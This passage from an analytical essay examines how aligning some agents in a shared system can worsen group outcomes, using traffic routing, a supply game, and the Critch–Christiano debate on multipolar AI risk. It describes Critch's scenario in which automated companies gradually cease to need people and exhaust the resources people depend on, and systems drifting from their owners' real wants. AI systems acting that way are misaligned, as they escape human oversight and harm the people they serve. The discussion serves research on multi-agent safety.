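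It is harder to guarantee that steering helps on more complicated road layouts. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) proves that steering the autonomous cars lowers the price of anarchy on networks of any layout if delays have the form $ax+b$. No such guarantee is possible for more general delays. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer proved in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010) that on some networks even the best steering of part of the traffic leaves a large loss.

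This negative result doesn't undermine the commitment reply, because the result compares steering with the *ideal* routing. To avoid a reversal, the fleet only has to do as well as selfish traffic. It can do that by sending its vehicles where they would have gone if they were selfish, which leaves the other drivers no reason to change. This guarantee requires a controller who looks for the best routing, so a fixed steering rule would need its own proof.

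### Where commitment stops working

A welfare-maximising agent may find it hard to keep its commitment. Once agent 2 has chosen moderate use, agent 1 could raise the total from 8 to 9 by giving freely. If agent 2 expects this, it will choose heavy use. So agent 1 needs something other than its objective to hold it to rationing, such as a published quota it can't change. Others must also be able to see the commitment and believe it will last, which is difficult if the developer updates the agent every few weeks.

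Wrong predictions are another danger. If agent 1 mistakenly expects agent 2 to stay moderate under a free supply, it will commit to giving freely and the total will fall to 6, just as it did without commitment. Prediction errors also make the lottery risky. With $q=0.49$, agent 2 prefers moderate use by only 0.02 points. If heavy use is worth 0.1 more to agent 2's person than agent 1 thinks, agent 2 will use heavily and the total will be about 4.6. With $q=0.4$, agent 2 would stay moderate despite this mistake, and the total would be 8.4. The old action is the safest, because agent 1 has already seen how agent 2 responds to it.

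A road planner who doesn't know how delays depend on traffic could choose a routing, watch where the selfish drivers settle, and try again. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) studies this kind of search. It finds that steering vehicles towards a target traffic pattern is significantly harder than reaching it with tolls, and leaves open how many trials steering would take on general networks.

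Sometimes the other agents have several possible responses to the same commitment. If agent 1 gives freely with a probability of exactly 1/2, both kinds of use are equally good for agent 2's person, and the expected total could be 8.5 or 4.5 depending on which one agent 2 chooses. Even if an agent repeats its old action, the collective outcome could get worse if the other agents settle into a different equilibrium. This can't happen in the usual traffic models, because every equilibrium that can follow a given routing of the fleet has the same travel times.

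With larger players, the possible responses can be very hard to work out. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* studies games in which one player commits to a resource and the others then settle into an equilibrium. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find even a rough approximation to the equilibrium that is best for the leader. This holds even if the leader has only one available action, so the difficulty lies entirely in working out where the followers might settle.

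The controller of a whole fleet can notice that cars take the places its vans give up, but drivers acting separately each have little chance of noticing this. An altruistic driver in the standard model takes everyone else's route as given, which seems reasonable for one van among thousands.

Finally, agents that can each commit may fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents each control half of a supply, and a third agent will use it heavily if either half is free. The total is 8 if both suppliers ration, 4 if only one does and 6 if neither does. Both suppliers maximise the total, predict the third agent's response correctly and commit at the same time. They reach 8 if each expects the other to ration, but if each expects the other to give freely, both give freely, because rationing alone would lower the total from 6 to 4. A supplier can repeat its own old action but can't make the other supplier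 do the same.

### Is aligning single systems worth it in a world of many?

The commitment reply concerns one improvement in a fixed group of agents. An older dispute is about whether alignment research itself does much good when many AI systems and institutions compete.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety", or preventing harms on the scale of human extinction. By alignment he meant getting a system to do what a person or institution wants. His main reason was that better alignment lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties governing them. He scored research areas for helpfulness to existential safety, calling the scores entirely subjective. Learning human preferences got 1 out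 of 10, methods for making group decisions got 7, and interpretability and accountability got 8 each.

This differs from a welfare reversal in a fixed group because the harm comes from changing *when* agents are deployed. Critch made a second argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), about processes that continue whichever agents carry out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one member wanders off. In his main scenario, companies automate their management because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other until they no longer need people, and they eventually use up the resources people depend on. Aligning or shutting down one company might not stop this, since others would take over its role.

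Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, disagreed. He pointed out that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to build systems that do things nobody wants. Aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements. He thought the companies in Critch's scenario must already contain misaligned systems, because a company that stops benefiting its shareholders is not doing what its owners want.

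Critch replied that each board might *choose* looser control. In his account, regular checks with the board keep an automated chief executive well aligned but slow the company down. Each board drops the checks to keep up with its rivals, though it wishes every company would keep them. Christiano answered that a system that pleases its owners from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as "alignment".

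They also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by 10 points a year, and alignment research then raises reliability's rate to 20 points a year.

| The company releases when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 75 | after 7.5 years, reliability 75 | after 3.75 years, reliability 75 |
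| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | after 7.5 years, reliability 75 | after 5 years, reliability 100 |

Critch thought real decisions were close to the first rule, under which research only brings the release forward. Christiano found something like the second rule more plausible. Companies may follow different rules for different products, so I doubt that one answer applies to all of them.

Another crux is how far a party falls behind its competitors if it devotes resources to human needs. Christiano considered a party that saves 95% of its income while the average is 99%. He estimated that its share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but expected ruthless competitors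 to pull ahead early on.

Neither position settles whether a particular improvement is safe. Christiano's strongest point is about the gravest failures, which can outweigh everything else. For example, a repair that lowers welfare by 2 points in ordinary use but removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points still gains 8 points on average. Critch's own arithmetic also supports taking small risks seriously. He calculates that for a 55% chance that a million operations are all safe, each must be about 99.99994% safe. But this defence applies to repairs that prevent disasters, and does little to justify making an already safe assistant slightly more devoted to its user.

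In the 2021 post, Critch describes changing agents and changing how they interact as "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary", so he did not want everyone to abandon alignment either.

### Alignment as a property of groups

Recent papers have begun to study the group as well as the agent. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, distinguish three targets: the task that agents share, the preferences of each agent's user, and broader human values. In their example, agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company organise medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where need is greatest, each government favours its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down.

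Carichon and colleagues warn that imposing one kind of alignment can worsen another, which is close to the claim of a reversal. In the earthquake example, an agent aligned more closely with one government might delay flights until that government's citizens were served. But the paper reports no experiment of this kind and draws mainly on studies of human groups, where people conform to confident leaders or leave responsibility to others.

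One proposed standard, *holistic alignment*, counts an agent as aligned only if its objectives fit those of the other agents and it ensures humanity's well-being. This standard makes it hard to study cases where aligning one agent better makes the collective outcome worse, because the definition of alignment already includes the outcome.

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned agents can still form a misaligned group. He cites Hammond and co-authors (2025) on three risks that arise between agents: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In his view, extending alignment to groups doesn't solve the problem, because each group then has to interact with people, institutions and other groups. Developers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

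One of his examples involves only one system. Predictive policing software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the software learns to send still more. Each recommendation may look reasonable given the data, but the software has changed the data it learns from. A developer who tested it on last year's records would miss this.

Großmann concludes that alignment is insufficient, not that it does harm, and he still regards it as an important form of risk control. He wants it combined with continuous monitoring after deployment, quick responses by developers and affected institutions, and clear responsibility for whoever deploys an agent. This is sensible if the effects of a change depend on how others adapt, because no certificate issued before release can cover what they will do later.

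### Choosing which agent to improve first

When a developer or regulator can influence several agents, the order in which it improves them matters. The supply game and the three roads both have a safe order and a harmful one.

| Improved first | Before | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply game: agent 1 | total 8 | total 6 | total 9 |
| Supply game: agent 2 | total 8 | total 8 | total 9 |
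| Three roads: vans | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Three roads: cars | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

In both cases, the safe order is to start with the agents that would take advantage of the other's kindness. These are agent 2 in the supply game and the cars in the road example. Improving them first has no visible benefit, so a developer who judged each change by its immediate benefit might never take this step.

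The losses from aligning agents in a harmful order can take a long time to recover. If agent 2's improvement comes a year after agent 1's, the pair loses 2 points per round during that year compared with leaving both agents alone. Afterwards it gains only 1 point per round, so it needs two more years to make up the loss.

Sometimes aligning agents one at a time makes the outcome worse along the way, whatever the order. In the two-stage trip from the section on altruistic drivers, all the drivers have the same options, and making any half of them altruistic raises the total from 4 to 5. In such a case, planners would have to change most of the drivers together or change the rules.

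### Helping on conditions

Agent 1 can do better than rationing if it sees how agent 2 behaves before it allocates the supply. It could announce that it will give freely if agent 2's use is moderate and ration if agent 2's use is heavy. Agent 2's person would then get 6 from moderate use and 3 from heavy use, so agent 2 would choose moderate use even though it is still selfish. Agent 1 would then give freely, and the total would be 9.

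The rule still works if agent 1 often misjudges agent 2's behaviour. Suppose it does so with probability $e$. Moderate use is then worth $6-2e$ to agent 2's person and heavy use $3+4e$, so agent 2 stays moderate as long as $e$ is below 1/2. With an error rate of 20%, the total is still 8.8 on average.

Discriminatory agents had this same advantage over Samaritans when people paid close attention to payoffs. It also depends on the same commitment, because a welfare-maximising agent that reconsidered after heavy use would give freely anyway.

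### Testing the mixtures that a rollout passes through

Carichon and colleagues call for simulations and measures to detect misalignment among interacting agents. The traffic results suggest including groups with intermediate shares of altruists, because the damage peaks between a small pilot and full adoption. On the three roads, a pilot that made only vans altruistic, amounting to 5% of all traffic, would lengthen the average trip from 60 minutes to 63, which ordinary variation could easily hide. A test in which every car and van was altruistic would show no harm either.

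A developer should therefore test the mixtures of old and new agents that will exist during the rollout, and let the other agents adapt before measuring welfare. The arrangement of the group may matter too. Großmann reports a finding by Bajaj and co-authors (2026) that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decisions, even when the models and prompts stay the same.

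### Changing the rules as well as the objective

If a developer can't change agent 2, whoever runs the shared machine can still charge a fee for heavy use. Suppose the fee is 2 points and goes to a common fund, so it doesn't count as a loss of welfare. With a free supply, heavy use is now worth 5 to agent 2's person, compared with 6 for moderate use.

| | Agent 1 selfish | Agent 1 maximises the total |
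|---|---|---|
| No fee | 8 | 6 |
| Fee of 2 for heavy use | 8 | 9 |

The fee alone doesn't improve the outcome, and the better objective alone makes it worse, but together they produce the best outcome. Agent 2 never pays the fee. Whoever sets the fee must be able to observe agent 2's use and know roughly how much agent 2 gains from heavy use, but doesn't need access to its training. Any fee above 1 point would work.

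Fees are only one kind of rule. Großmann also points to Truong and co-authors (2026), who suggest testing whether rules, monitoring and sanctions keep agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, and whether the group can recover after a failure. A new rule needs testing in mixed groups as much as a new objective does, because agents may differ in how they respond to it. In Brown and Marden's work on tolls, for example, a toll that half the drivers ignored made traffic worse than having no toll.
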